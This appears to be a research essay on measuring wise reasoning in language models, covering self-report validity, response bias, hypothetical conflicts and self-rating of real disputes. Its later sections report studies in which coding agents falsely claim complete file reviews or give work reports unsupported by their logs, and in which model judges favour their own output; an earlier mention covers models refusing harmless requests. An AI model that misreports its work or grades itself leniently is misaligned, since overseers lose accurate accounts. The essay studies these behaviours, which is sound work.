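Two questionnaires about the same values or traits gave similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 and .77, but rankings by questionnaire and by reply correlated at only .11 to .31. The replies were still somewhat related to what the questionnaires measure, because people's questionnaire scores helped to predict which of these replies they identified with.

The researchers attribute part of the gap to questionnaire items that make it obvious what they measure. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the models answered less consistently. All 21 SWIS statements describe wise conduct, so they are about as obvious as items can be.

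Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether human questionnaires ask models about the wrong things. The study used 300 new items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers formed five reliable factors, but the models' self-ratings correlated at only .09 on average with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies. The people's ratings correlated at .51 with ratings by a panel of other models, so they were not just noise. The self-ratings came closest to the people's ratings for wordiness (.40), though with 25 models even this figure is uncertain. For caution, on which human raters were most reliable, the correlation was −.14.

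Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, offer some evidence in favour of models' self-reports. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o, a survey about shopping recommendations, and the answers generally met the usual validity criteria. But those answers predicted only other survey answers, about intentions to buy from Amazon. The models had never bought anything there, so the study could not compare their answers with actual purchases. It shows that models can reproduce how people's answers to such questions relate to each other, but not that models can describe themselves accurately.

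### Response bias in a scale without reversed items

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer a reason why self-ratings can look so orderly and predict so little. They separate a respondent's trait, θ, from a response bias, *b*, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected averages are:

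ordinary statements: θ + *b*

reversed statements: 6 − θ + *b*

A model with a middling trait of 3 and a bias of 1.5 would average 4.5 on both kinds of statement. A model with a trait of 4.5 and no bias would average 4.5 on the ordinary statements and 1.5 on the reversed ones. The SWIS has no reversed statements, so both models would score 4.5 on it.

The correlation ρ between the two averages also shows whether traits or bias explain more of the differences among respondents. It is negative if traits explain more, because respondents who agree with ordinary statements then tend to disagree with reversed ones, and positive if bias explains more. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance from the two sources. For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of this variance in people and 84 percent in models. Across five personality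 traits, bias accounted for 9–16 percent in people and 81–90 percent in models.

The bias went in both directions, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain it. It was smaller in the commercial models, which were about as biased as the median person on two of the five traits. Newer models may therefore do better, though the profiles of GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model still changed noticeably with the kind of statement the researchers used.

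Bias also makes a scale look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' internal consistency fell as the share of reversed items rose (*r* = −.95). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha ran from .85 to .96, a range that includes the .91 to .94 found for people on the SWIS. Bias alone could therefore produce an alpha of .93 in a study of models.

### The same failures in people

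People also explain their behaviour badly. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared several pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, using general ideas about why people act.

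In research on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is a close parallel, except that the model usually rejected the planted word and accepted it only after Lindsey had also tampered with its earlier activations.

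Marta's ratings of her argument with Ines can be doubted for the same reasons. But Nisbett and Wilson's point applies most directly to reports of causes. The shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen but not why, and Marta may well remember a thought without knowing how it affected her behaviour.

Her ratings are backed by validation evidence from people, but no comparable evidence exists for models. On personality questionnaires, models' self-ratings predicted their behaviour poorly, and response bias explained most of the differences between models.

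### A rating of perspective-taking after a real disagreement

The model's rating of 4 for "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective" covers both what is visible in the conversation and what is hidden. If the model restated the tenant's worry about the deposit and changed the summary to address it, any reader can see that. The rating can be based on the same text, so it may be correct, but it adds little to what another careful reader would find.

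"Made an effort" also refers to what happened while the model produced its reply. No experiment described here shows that a model can report this. The closest experiments, which used planted hints, suggest that models often don't mention an influence even when it changed their answer.

Researchers could test this directly with an open model. They could look for a pattern of activations that accompanies attention to another person's viewpoint, and check that it affects what the model writes. They could then weaken the pattern during the contract dispute, keep the conversation's wording the same, and ask the model for its ratings. If the rating for perspective-taking fell and the ratings for unrelated statements did not, the perspective-taking rating would depend on more than the visible text. If all the ratings fell together, the researchers would have shifted the model's general way of answering,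 which is roughly what one would expect from Martorell and Bianchi's results.

Until someone finds such an effect, the 4 is best treated as the model's description of the exchange and checked against the exchange itself. It is also weak evidence of how the model will behave in the next dispute, because in most models the link between self-description and sycophancy disappeared in a new conversation. Averaging all 21 ratings or repeating the questionnaire many times would reduce random error but would not remove a bias that pushes every rating the same way.

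## Replacing the memory with a hypothetical conflict

A researcher who wants to avoid invented memories can replace the remembered conflict with a hypothetical one, which either the model imagines or the researcher supplies. The table shows four versions, each with a sample prompt and a statement that the model could rate afterwards.

| Substitute | Sample prompt | Statement to rate |
|---|---|---|
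| Imagined conflict of one's own | "Imagine that a close friend owes you money and has stopped answering your messages." | "I would try to see my friend's side" |
| Advice to a stranger | "Marta lent her friend Ines 400 euros six months ago, and Ines hasn't paid it back. What should Marta do?" | "Marta should try to see Ines's side" |
| Character with a supplied life history | "You are Tomás, a 46-year-old roofer. Your memories are attached. Think of a recent disagreement with a friend." | "I tried to see my friend's side" |
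| Conflict an AI agent could meet | "You wrote a report for a client, who says your main conclusion is wrong and tells you to delete it." | "I would try to see the client's side" |

The researcher wrote Tomás's past. The other prompts let a model answer without claiming that anything has happened to it, so it doesn't have to invent an episode. But the ratings no longer describe the model's past conduct, and what they describe instead depends on how the statements are worded.

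### From "I did" to "I would" and "one should"

Marta's rating for "I tried to see Ines's side" is accurate if it matches how hard she tried. "I would try" is a prediction, which her behaviour in the next quarrel could prove wrong. "One should try" is a judgement about good conduct, which Marta could hold without ever acting on it. A man who shouts at his brother every Christmas may sincerely agree that one should listen. He ought to rate himself low on "I listened", and his rating for "I would listen" depends on whether he expects to behave differently this Christmas.

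People seem to endorse wise strategies more than they report using them. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, adapted 19 statements from the work on the SWIS and asked people how useful each strategy would be for resolving a conflict, from 1 (very useless) to 5 (very useful). Students who thought of a troubled relationship of their own rated the strategies 3.70 on average. In the last SWIS sample, people's reports of what they had actually done averaged 2.94. The size of the gap means little because the two studies used different people and different scale labels, but its direction is as expected.

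"One should" is therefore probably the least informative wording for a language model. Models are trained on a great deal of text about how people ought to treat each other, and a high score may reflect only that training. An answer worded as "I would" is at least a prediction the researcher can check. The check is necessary because, for most of the models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, the link between self-descriptions and behaviour disappeared in a new conversation.

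The Crimea sample from the SWIS research suggests a way to keep the past tense. Those respondents rated how they had reasoned while writing about the conflict, so "I did" referred to something they had done a few minutes earlier. A model can likewise answer a supplied problem and then rate its answer, and a reader can compare the ratings with the text. However, models are still limited in what they can report about their own processing.

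The SWIS facet of taking an outsider's viewpoint does not transfer well to other people's conflicts. The raters in the Crimea study did not score it, because the respondents were already outsiders. A model that advises Marta is also an outsider.

### Other people's problems and one's own

People reason differently about a problem when it is their own, even if they only imagine it. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) reports three experiments that compared how people reason about their own problems and about other people's. The title refers to the biblical king who advised others wisely but managed his own life badly.

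In the first experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined an infidelity. Half imagined that their own partner had confessed to sleeping with a close friend of theirs, and half imagined that this had happened to their best friend. They then rated, for example, how important it was to search for a compromise and how far they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also described how things might develop, and judges counted the different outcomes they foresaw. Those who thought about their friend's relationship scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher, a large difference.

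The second experiment, with 120 students, added an instruction to reflect on the infidelity using either "I" and "me" or their own name and "he" or "she". Students who thought about their own relationship in the third person scored higher than those who used the first person, and about as high as students who thought about a friend's. In the third experiment, 469 adults imagined a betrayal involving friends or family. The gap between thinking about one's own conflict and a friend's was smaller than in the first experiment, explaining about 5 percent of the variance in scores instead of 25, and thinking in the third person again narrowed it. People aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as people aged 20 to 40.

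All of these conflicts were imaginary, and Grossmann and Kross call for research on other situations in daily life. But the students who imagined the infidelity had real partners to think of, and a model does not. A model might still write less wisely about "your partner" than about "your friend's partner", because it has learned from text by people who write about both, and probably from descriptions of this well-known study. Such a gap would not show that the conflict was in any sense the model's own. The pronoun results are also a practical reason to keep the grammatical person the same in every prompt when comparing models.

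The evidence from real conflicts is weaker. In their first study, Huynh and colleagues asked 267 students to think about either their own troubled relationship or a friend's. In their second, 356 adults answered questions about both.

| Average usefulness of wise strategies (1–5) | Own conflict | Friend's conflict | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, separate groups | 3.70 | 3.99 | about 0.45 |
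| Second study, same people | 3.79 | 3.85 | about 0.07 |

The difference in the second study was not statistically significant (*p* = .099). Everyone in that study rated their own conflict first and could have repeated those answers for their friend's, which may explain part of the decline. Participants also rated what would be useful, and people may find it easier to recognize a good strategy for their own quarrel than to use it.

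Subtracting the usual gap from a score for advice would not reliably give a score for one's own conflicts, because the size of the gap is uncertain and seems to differ between people. In the first study, the gap was small and not significant among students who strongly wanted to pursue ideals and contribute to others. The second study showed a similar pattern, but according to the published correction the pattern was not significant (*p* = .067). Nobody knows how large the gap would be for a model, or whether the idea of such a gap makes sense for one.

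A substitute could still be useful if it raised everyone's score but kept respondents in the same order. The best evidence comes from the Crimea sample, whose 240 members also rated their reasoning in a remembered quarrel with a friend. The two scores correlated at .44, which is only about 19 percent of shared variance. But scores from two remembered quarrels correlated at .29 and .48 in the same research, so the distant political conflict predicted how people ranked on a remembered quarrel about as well as a second remembered quarrel did.

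Brienza and colleagues conclude that people's strategies may generalize from one domain to the other, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a supplied conflict. But respondents rated nearly the same statements twice, so some of the correlation may come from a habit of giving high ratings. That habit seems much stronger in language models, judging by the personality questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues examined. A correlation of .44 between two conflicts would therefore be weaker evidence of generalization in models than in people.

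Whose conflict it is affects which kind of wisdom an answer can show. In *Personal Wisdom* (2008), Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger distinguished general wisdom, which is insight into life from an observer's position, from personal wisdom, which is insight into one's own life. The Berlin problem about the 15-year-old girl measures general wisdom. To measure personal wisdom, they had people think aloud about themselves as a friend, including their strengths and weaknesses. A model's advice to Marta can show something like general wisdom. Personal wisdom is harder to apply to a model because it presupposes a life to have insight into, although a model's understanding of how it tends to treat users might loosely resemble it.

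### Imagined choices and real ones

People who answer "I would" may also not do what they say. In a 2018 experiment, the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets showed participants two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They told them that the five mice would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

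Eighty-four percent of the people in front of the cages pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who imagined the situation said they would. Participants' earlier answers to a set of traditional moral dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button, but they were related to how people experienced the decision, for instance how uncomfortable it made them.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that the researchers had overlooked evidence linking such answers to real behaviour. They also argued that these dilemmas are most useful for finding out how people think, and that predicting behaviour was never their main purpose. A further objection is that the traditional dilemmas concern human lives. People may treat mice differently, so it is not surprising that answers about humans fail to predict behaviour towards mice. This objection does not explain the difference between 84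 and 66 percent, because both groups considered the same mice.

If Plunkett and Greene are right about the purpose of dilemmas, a model's written reasoning about a supplied conflict may be worth studying even if it predicts nothing. But the SWIS asks what respondents did and thought in a conflict, and someone who replaces "I did" with "I would" usually hopes to learn about conduct. The experiment gives reason for caution about that use. It doesn't show whether people overrate or underrate their patience in quarrels, since pressing a button to save four mice from a shock is a very different act.

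A conflict that people expect to have is closer to real life than one they only imagine. Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann studied wise reasoning about such future challenges in relationships and linked it to more adaptive feelings towards the other person afterwards. But according to PsyPost's *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict* (2020), wise reasoning did not directly affect the outcome of the conflict in either study. Peetz and Grossmann point out that the outcome probably depends on things outside one person's control. A test of a model's "I would" ratings should therefore look at how the model behaves in a later disagreement, not at whether the user ends up satisfied.

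Imagining a future conflict may also change how people reason. According to the University of Waterloo's *Maintaining healthy relationships*, research by Alex Huynh, Grossmann and a colleague found that couples can defuse an argument by picturing their relationship in the future, which draws attention away from their current feelings. The same respondent might therefore give wiser answers when asked about next month's quarrel than about last month's.

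### Rewriting the statements for a model

Lin offers the most detailed advice on adapting a human scale. Lin says that researchers must first show that the construct means something for a language model, and that changing the wording alone is not enough. For example, conscientiousness in a model could be a tendency to organize answers systematically and follow instructions carefully, but it can't be effortful self-discipline.

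Lin then gives three rules for writing the statements:

1. Keep the role that a statement plays in the theory, and remove content that presupposes a human body, human experience or a personal past.
2. Prefer concrete scenarios, with scores based on what the model can be seen to do, over general questions about itself.
3. Do not reuse the published statements word for word. Write several versions and test whether they give the same results.

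The rules could be applied to the SWIS statement "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect." Under the first rule, the researcher removes the past tense and the friend. Under the second, the researcher describes a tenant who objects to the model's summary of a rental contract and asks the model to reply to the tenant. Raters score whether the reply identifies a point on which the summary may have been wrong. Under the third, the researcher writes a second scenario with the same structure, perhaps about a disputed translation, and checks whether models rank similarly on both.

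The result might be a decent test of intellectual humility in written replies, but it is no longer a situation-anchored measure. Lin's rules preserve the facets of wise reasoning but remove the remembered event, which made the SWIS different and is the main reason to expect less flattering answers on it than on a global scale. Removing autobiographical content is sensible for most questionnaires, where a stray reference to childhood is a flaw in an otherwise usable item.

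The third rule addresses the risk that a model has already read the test. The SWIS statements and the standard wisdom problems are in published papers, often with an explanation of what counts as a good answer. If a model does better on the published wording than on a fair paraphrase, it is probably retrieving something it has learned. Small changes can also have large effects for other reasons. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a problem about false beliefs fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may be less fragile, but a researcher can find out only by testing several versions of a problem.

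Lin also warns against prompts that name the quality being tested. A request to describe how a highly conscientious person would plan the week mainly measures how well a model follows instructions. "How would a wise friend answer Ines?" has the same fault, and wording the prompt with "one should" comes close.

The score then needs a name. Lin recommends using a plain description of the measured behaviour by default. Lin would allow a label such as "conscientiousness-analogous" only with an explicit argument for the similarity, and the human term only after researchers have shown that the measure works equivalently in people and models. Lin's worked example uses the name "self-referential response consistency" rather than "LLM selfhood".

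A suitable name for the adapted statement above might be "acknowledgement of possible error in replies to supplied disputes". The name is clumsy, but readers would be unlikely to compare a score under it with Marta's 2.0 for intellectual humility.

### Dilemmas that an AI agent could meet

*Imagining and building wise machines* proposes new variants of the human tasks, as well as problems that AI agents might face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. The scoring should cover the reasoning as well as the chosen action, because a model may choose well for a poor reason. The aim is to find out whether models can reason wisely about themselves as well as about people. These problems require no memory, and they are closer to the model's own situation than a friend's unpaid debt is. Models already work as agents, so a client could really make the request in the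 sample prompt.

Such a dilemma still has to resemble the conflicts in the SWIS. If two managers have booked the same room and an agent must decide who gets it, the agent is a mediator, and the task is similar to giving advice. But in Marta's argument with Ines, one of the two positions was Marta's own. The dilemma about the report is closer to Marta's situation, since the client rejects a conclusion that the agent reached. Looking for a compromise would then involve the agent's own position, and intellectual humility would mean doubting it.

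Even this dilemma lacks some of what makes human quarrels hard. Marta stood to lose money and a friend, but it isn't clear what, if anything, the agent stands to lose. Without a stake, the gap between reasoning about one's own problems and reasoning about other people's may not arise. A model may also recognize the dilemma as a test, and then its answer might not match what it would do for a real client. *Imagining and building wise machines* accepts that prior testing has limits and says there is no substitute for real-world experience.

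Recent results from another set of dilemmas show how hard it can be to tell models apart. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave seven everyday problems to models from nine families. In one, a colleague you like has made a spreadsheet error in a report that management has already praised, and asks you not to mention it. The models ranked five responses, ranging from reporting the mistake at once to leaving it alone, by how ethically preferable they were.

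The researchers scored each ranking by how well it matched the order in which the responses express a virtue such as practical wisdom or courage. More than 100 people had judged each of these orders, and at least 95 percent had confirmed it. If the model gives the top response 5 points and the bottom one 1, and the confirmed order does the same, one can multiply the two values for each response and add up the products. Perfect agreement gives 55 and a complete reversal gives 35, so

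score = 100 × (sum − 35) / 20

A random ranking would score 50 on average. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a perfect ranking lowers the sum by 1 and the score by 5.

The nine models' practical wisdom scores ranged from 87.4 to 93.4, and this 6-point range is little more than the effect of one such swap per dilemma. Each model completed the questionnaire only three to six times. On the virtue where a model's score was least certain, the 95 percent confidence interval was ±3.6 to ±4.8 points, depending on the model. The interval for practical wisdom may be narrower, but most of the differences between models are still too small to take seriously. The models differed more on courage, where the range was about 11 points.

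The models probably all know which responses people consider sensible, and the problems were probably not difficult enough to show any differences beyond that, so the results don't show that the models are equally wise. Nearly everyone accepted the confirmed orders. People also saw the proposed order before judging it, which Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge may have encouraged them to agree.

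The prompt also instructed the models not to explain their answers, so the scores don't show how the models reasoned. Two models could both put an honest correction first, one because its reasoning took account of the colleague's embarrassment and the other because honesty usually comes first in such lists. A test that followed *Imagining and building wise machines* more closely might separate them. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos do not claim that models possess virtues, but the name "practical wisdom" shows why Lin's advice on labels is useful, since someone who saw only the scores could easily take them for a measure of wise reasoning.

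### Synthetic life histories

A researcher could also leave the SWIS as it is and give the model a past. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) starts from a brief description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York, and generates a detailed life history leading up to it. One part of the program fills in the person's background, including historical events, family and friends. Another divides the life into periods with milestones. A third writes memories at three levels of detail: summaries of a period, recurring activities and single events.

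For the single events, several copies of a model act out a scene. One plans the story, another moves it along, and a third plays the main character and writes the character's thoughts, words and actions. Most of these detailed scenes fall within the last five years of the character's life. When someone later talks to the character, the program retrieves the memories that fit the situation.

Such a character could complete a nearly unchanged SWIS. Tomás could recall an argument with a friend, give the weekday and the place, and rate what he did. Unlike the quarrel with Daniel, his argument would have a fixed text that existed before the questionnaire. The text would also include his thoughts at the time, which no researcher has for Marta. A researcher could check his rating for intellectual humility against the doubts he had in the scene.

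But the rating would be accurate about Tomás. If the brief description is of a patient man who settles disputes on building sites, the program chooses milestones and scenes to match. A second character, Rui, might hold grudges for decades. If the same model scores 4.2 as Tomás and 2.1 as Rui, the difference must come from their life histories.

Tang and Guo judge their method by how well a model plays its character, which is a different goal from measuring the model. With the generated memories, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 4.61 out of 5 on a role-play test, against 4.35 with the best of five other methods. But it scored lower on avoiding toxic language than it did with any of those methods. A supplied past can therefore make a model's replies worse as well as more lifelike, which is another reason not to treat those replies as the model's usual behavior.

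*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated interviewees to test AI systems that conduct interviews, a purpose that suits them better. Each interviewee has about 200 generated memories and a low, medium or high setting for six traits, including memory and capacity for self-reflection. For each question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting. Three experts in qualitative research rated excerpts from these interviews about as realistic as excerpts from interviews with people (3.51 against 3.34 on a four-point scale, not a significant difference).

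The simulated interviews also predicted how well five AI interviewers would do with 450 real participants, with an average correlation of .86 across 12 measures. This supports using simulated people to try out a procedure. For example, a researcher could use them to find out whether the SWIS reconstruction questions are confusing or whether an automated interviewer suggests answers to respondents.

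The study by Ivey and colleagues does not support using simulated interviewees to measure the model that plays them, because the researchers set each interviewee's capacity for self-reflection in advance. If a character with the low setting then got a low wisdom score, the questionnaire would have detected the setting. That might be useful evidence about the questionnaire, but it would reveal little about the model.

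To learn about the model from such characters, a researcher would have to give the same life histories to several models. If one model rated itself higher than the others across 30 different characters, the histories could not explain the difference. The difference would show a tendency in how that model portrays people, but the researcher would still have to find out whether this tendency is related to how the model treats users.

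### What each substitute keeps and loses

The substitutes keep different parts of the original measure. The table assumes that the researcher supplies the details of the conflict.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict of one's own | The respondent is one of the two parties, so all five facets apply at least in the story. | Past conduct. "I would" is a prediction, and a model with no friends may never have a chance to test it. |
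| Advice to a stranger | Everyone answers about the same problem, and raters can score the written reasoning. | The respondent's own part in the conflict, most of the outsider's viewpoint, and personal as opposed to general wisdom. |
| Character with a supplied life history | The SWIS wording, the reconstruction questions and a fixed event to check the ratings against. | The model as the subject of the measurement. The score belongs to the character. |
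| Conflict an AI agent could meet | The model's own role, and a prediction that a later disagreement could confirm or refute. | Friendship and personal stakes as people know them, and any direct comparison with human SWIS scores. |

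## Using a disagreement the model actually took part in

Language models do get into disagreements, for example when a user rejects their work, another model bargains with them, or the instructions for a long task conflict. A transcript of such a dispute is the closest counterpart to Marta's remembered argument with Ines. The SWIS statements can stay in the past tense, and anyone with the transcript can check the model's ratings against what it wrote.

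No published study appears to have put the whole procedure together, but researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

### From the dispute to the comparison

The dispute over the rental contract is a good candidate because the model defended a position of its own. A negotiation in which two models represent a buyer and a seller is also a good candidate. Conflicting instructions fit less well because the agent may only be mediating, for example between a developer who tells it to keep all customer records and a customer who asks it to delete theirs.

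A researcher who stages disputes can give every model the same objection. Disputes from real conversations are more natural, but one model may have had politer users than another. The researcher should select these disputes by a rule, such as using the first message in which a user rejects a conclusion, because a model allowed to choose could pick the dispute that makes it look best.

The procedure then has five steps:

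1. Keep the complete transcript, including the system prompt, any reasoning text and the exact version of the model.
2. Ask the model to reconstruct the dispute: what it was about, where in the conversation it began, what each side wanted and what changed.
3. Ask for the 21 ratings, with "the user" in place of the friend.
4. Have independent raters score the same transcript on the same statements without seeing the model's ratings.
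5. Compare the two sets of ratings statement by statement.

Human participants did something similar for *KODIS* (2025), a collection of staged disputes. They argued with a partner and then rated the tactics each of them had used. They also answered questions about what their partner wanted, which tested whether they had understood the other side. A researcher could add such a test to the contract dispute by giving the user a private ranking of the deposit, the notice period and repairs, and later asking the model to guess it. If the model guessed wrong, its 4 for perspective-taking would be doubtful.

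Raters will not be able to score every statement, because some are about thoughts that left no trace in the text. They could suitably follow the rule used in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Annotators in that study accepted a claim only if the records supported it, and rejected it if the records contradicted it or fell short of what it asserted. They left the claim unresolved if the relevant evidence was missing.

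At least some of the raters should be people. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared a model's verdicts with their own on 99 claims by coding agents. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while they accepted 36 percent. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of .185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

However, agreement with raters can't establish self-knowledge, because the raters see only the transcript. A model with more information about its own reasoning might justifiably give different answers. The researcher therefore also needs a result that nobody can infer from the transcript.

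One way to get it is to rerun the dispute from just before the model revised its summary, keeping the user's argument but removing the annoyance. If the model still takes up the tenant's point in most reruns, the argument probably mattered, and if it doesn't, the annoyance probably did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses the same principle, comparing a model's report of whether an edit would change its answer with what the edit actually does. Nobody can rerun Marta's argument with Ines, so the model is easier to study in this respect.

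### Two controls and a worked example

In the first control, another model rates the transcript as if it were its own. In the second, the original model rates a transcript that the researcher falsely attributes to it.

Suppose models A and B each take part in 150 staged contract disputes, and both models and a group of people rate the transcripts on the four statements about perspective-taking. The researcher reruns each dispute 20 times without the annoyance and counts how often the model that took part still takes up the tenant's point. The numbers below are made up, and each column shows a different possible outcome.

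| Invented result | Self-knowledge | Mere reading | Self-favouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Points above people's ratings** | | | |
| A rates its own transcripts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B rates A's transcripts as its own | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A rates B's transcripts as its own | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Correlation with the reruns** | | | |
| A rates its own transcripts | .60 | .35 | .35 |
| B rates A's transcripts as its own | .35 | .35 | .35 |
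| A rates B's transcripts as its own | .35 | .35 | .35 |

In the first column, A's ratings of its own disputes predict the reruns better than B's ratings of the same text. If A were simply a better reader than B, it would also do well on B's transcripts, but it does not. The remaining explanation is that A has some information about itself that B lacks. That information could still be about A's general habits, such as giving in to annoyed users, rather than about what happened in a particular dispute.

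In the second column, it makes no difference who took part. A's ratings may be quite accurate, but any careful reader could have supplied them.

The third column shows higher ratings without better predictions. The calculation follows Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, who compare ratings of one fixed text:

self-favouring = rating by the model that wrote the text − average rating by outsiders

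If A rates its own transcripts 4.1 and people rate them 3.0, the difference is 1.1. If A also rates B's transcripts 0.6 too high when they are presented as A's own, the remaining 0.5 is specific to text A actually wrote. The 0.6 may just be general leniency, which the researcher could check by having A rate B's transcripts again under a stranger's name.

A real model could show both self-knowledge and self-favouring, because self-knowledge concerns which disputes get the higher ratings and self-favouring concerns how high the ratings are overall. A study needs about 150 disputes to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .60 and .35, if the correlations are treated as independent. Fewer may be enough here, since A and B rate the same transcripts.

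### Models as judges of their own conversations

The nearest existing study, *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), used transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot that ran on GPT-3.5. Five models read the transcripts in the robot's role and rated statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". The researchers compared these ratings with the people's own reports.

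The correlations ranged from .46 to .72 for enjoyment, but all five were negative for how comfortable the person had felt, between −.44 and −.67. The models apparently treated lively participation as a sign of comfort, although some of the liveliest participants found the conversation strange. The models' ratings were also very consistent from one run to the next.

The models appear to have done this just by reading the conversations. Ratings hardly changed when the researchers varied the description of the robot's identity or left it out. The more capable models generally did better, even though GPT-3.5 had produced the robot's side of the conversations. But the statements concerned the other person's experience, so the study can't show whether a model has any special information about its own conduct.

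There is much more evidence that models favour their own output. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 medical questions from physicians and then rank the eight anonymous answers to each question. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. The advantage was smaller for conversations with a simulated patient, 0.53 to 0.62 positions, and did not clearly depend on length. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), every open model that graded conversations also favoured its own, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model.

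Gemini 3.1 Pro is an apparent exception in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026). It scored its own translations about the same as Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did. But it scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than those judges did, so its own translations still did well by comparison.

Models may favour their own text partly because it is familiar to them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models are more certain what comes next when they process their own replies than when they process another model's. The difference appeared in all five models they compared, was absent before post-training, and grew with model size.

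This kind of familiarity does not mean that a model can tell who wrote a text. Davidson and colleagues asked ten models from 2024 to pick out their own answers and found no consistent ability to do so. The models tended to pick the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. Such a model might accept a transcript of a wisely handled dispute as its own and reject one of a badly handled dispute.

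The most useful evidence for designing the controls comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models rated the correctness or risk of code and other actions. A model judged the same action more favourably when it appeared in the model's own earlier message than when a user presented it in a new chat. This effect was strongest for actions the model had produced itself, and in the coding tests it often disappeared when another model had written the code. The effect was also larger for faulty code than for correct code. If the same applies to disputes, a model will overrate itself most on the ones it handled badly.

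Merely telling the model that it had written the code changed the average rating by only about half a point out of ten. But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a large effect from a label: models tended to stick to their earlier answers, but hardly did so when told that the answers came from another model. Perhaps a label that denies authorship affects a model more than one that asserts it. For the false-attribution control, the researcher should therefore put B's messages where A's own would normally appear, rather than rely on a statement that A wrote them.

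A model might still notice the substitution. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models only sometimes notice that earlier messages were not theirs, and that some claim successful transcripts as their own more readily than failed ones.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, told fifteen models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. When their reasoning was in view, nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of trials. When their earlier message contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Such models had apparently been comparing the claim with their earlier text. A false transcript that is consistent throughout would contain nothing that contradicts the claim. In the same paper, people missed 91 percent of similar swaps.

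Other raters may therefore judge a model's visible conduct better than the model itself does. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), people rated models' personalities from their dialogues, and these ratings were closer to those of observing models than to the models' self-ratings. This was true for every trait and model tested, although self-ratings were as good or slightly better for ranking on some traits.

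### Agents' reports compared with their logs

A coding agent's closing report also describes what the agent has just done, and it can be checked against a log. Yang and colleagues found that 162 of 435 such reports, or 37 percent, contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, most overstated success.

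In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files that were small enough to read in full. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 percent of the reports on those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. The test was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read.

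These agents could have checked which files they had opened, because the record was in their own context. Access to a transcript therefore does not guarantee that a model will consult it before describing itself. Reports on code differ from ratings of a dispute, but both invite the respondent to say that it did what a good worker or a wise person would do. The reconstruction step might help if the model has to quote the messages in which it took the user's view into account. Researchers could easily test this by leaving the step out for half of the disputes.

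Omissions are harder to interpret. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the final reports from 5,115 coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. A model that opens the contract dispute with "let me look at this from the tenant's side" might likewise rate itself highly for considering the tenant's side, even if it then only defends its summary. Raters should compare the model's self-ratings with its later messages as well as with that opening statement.

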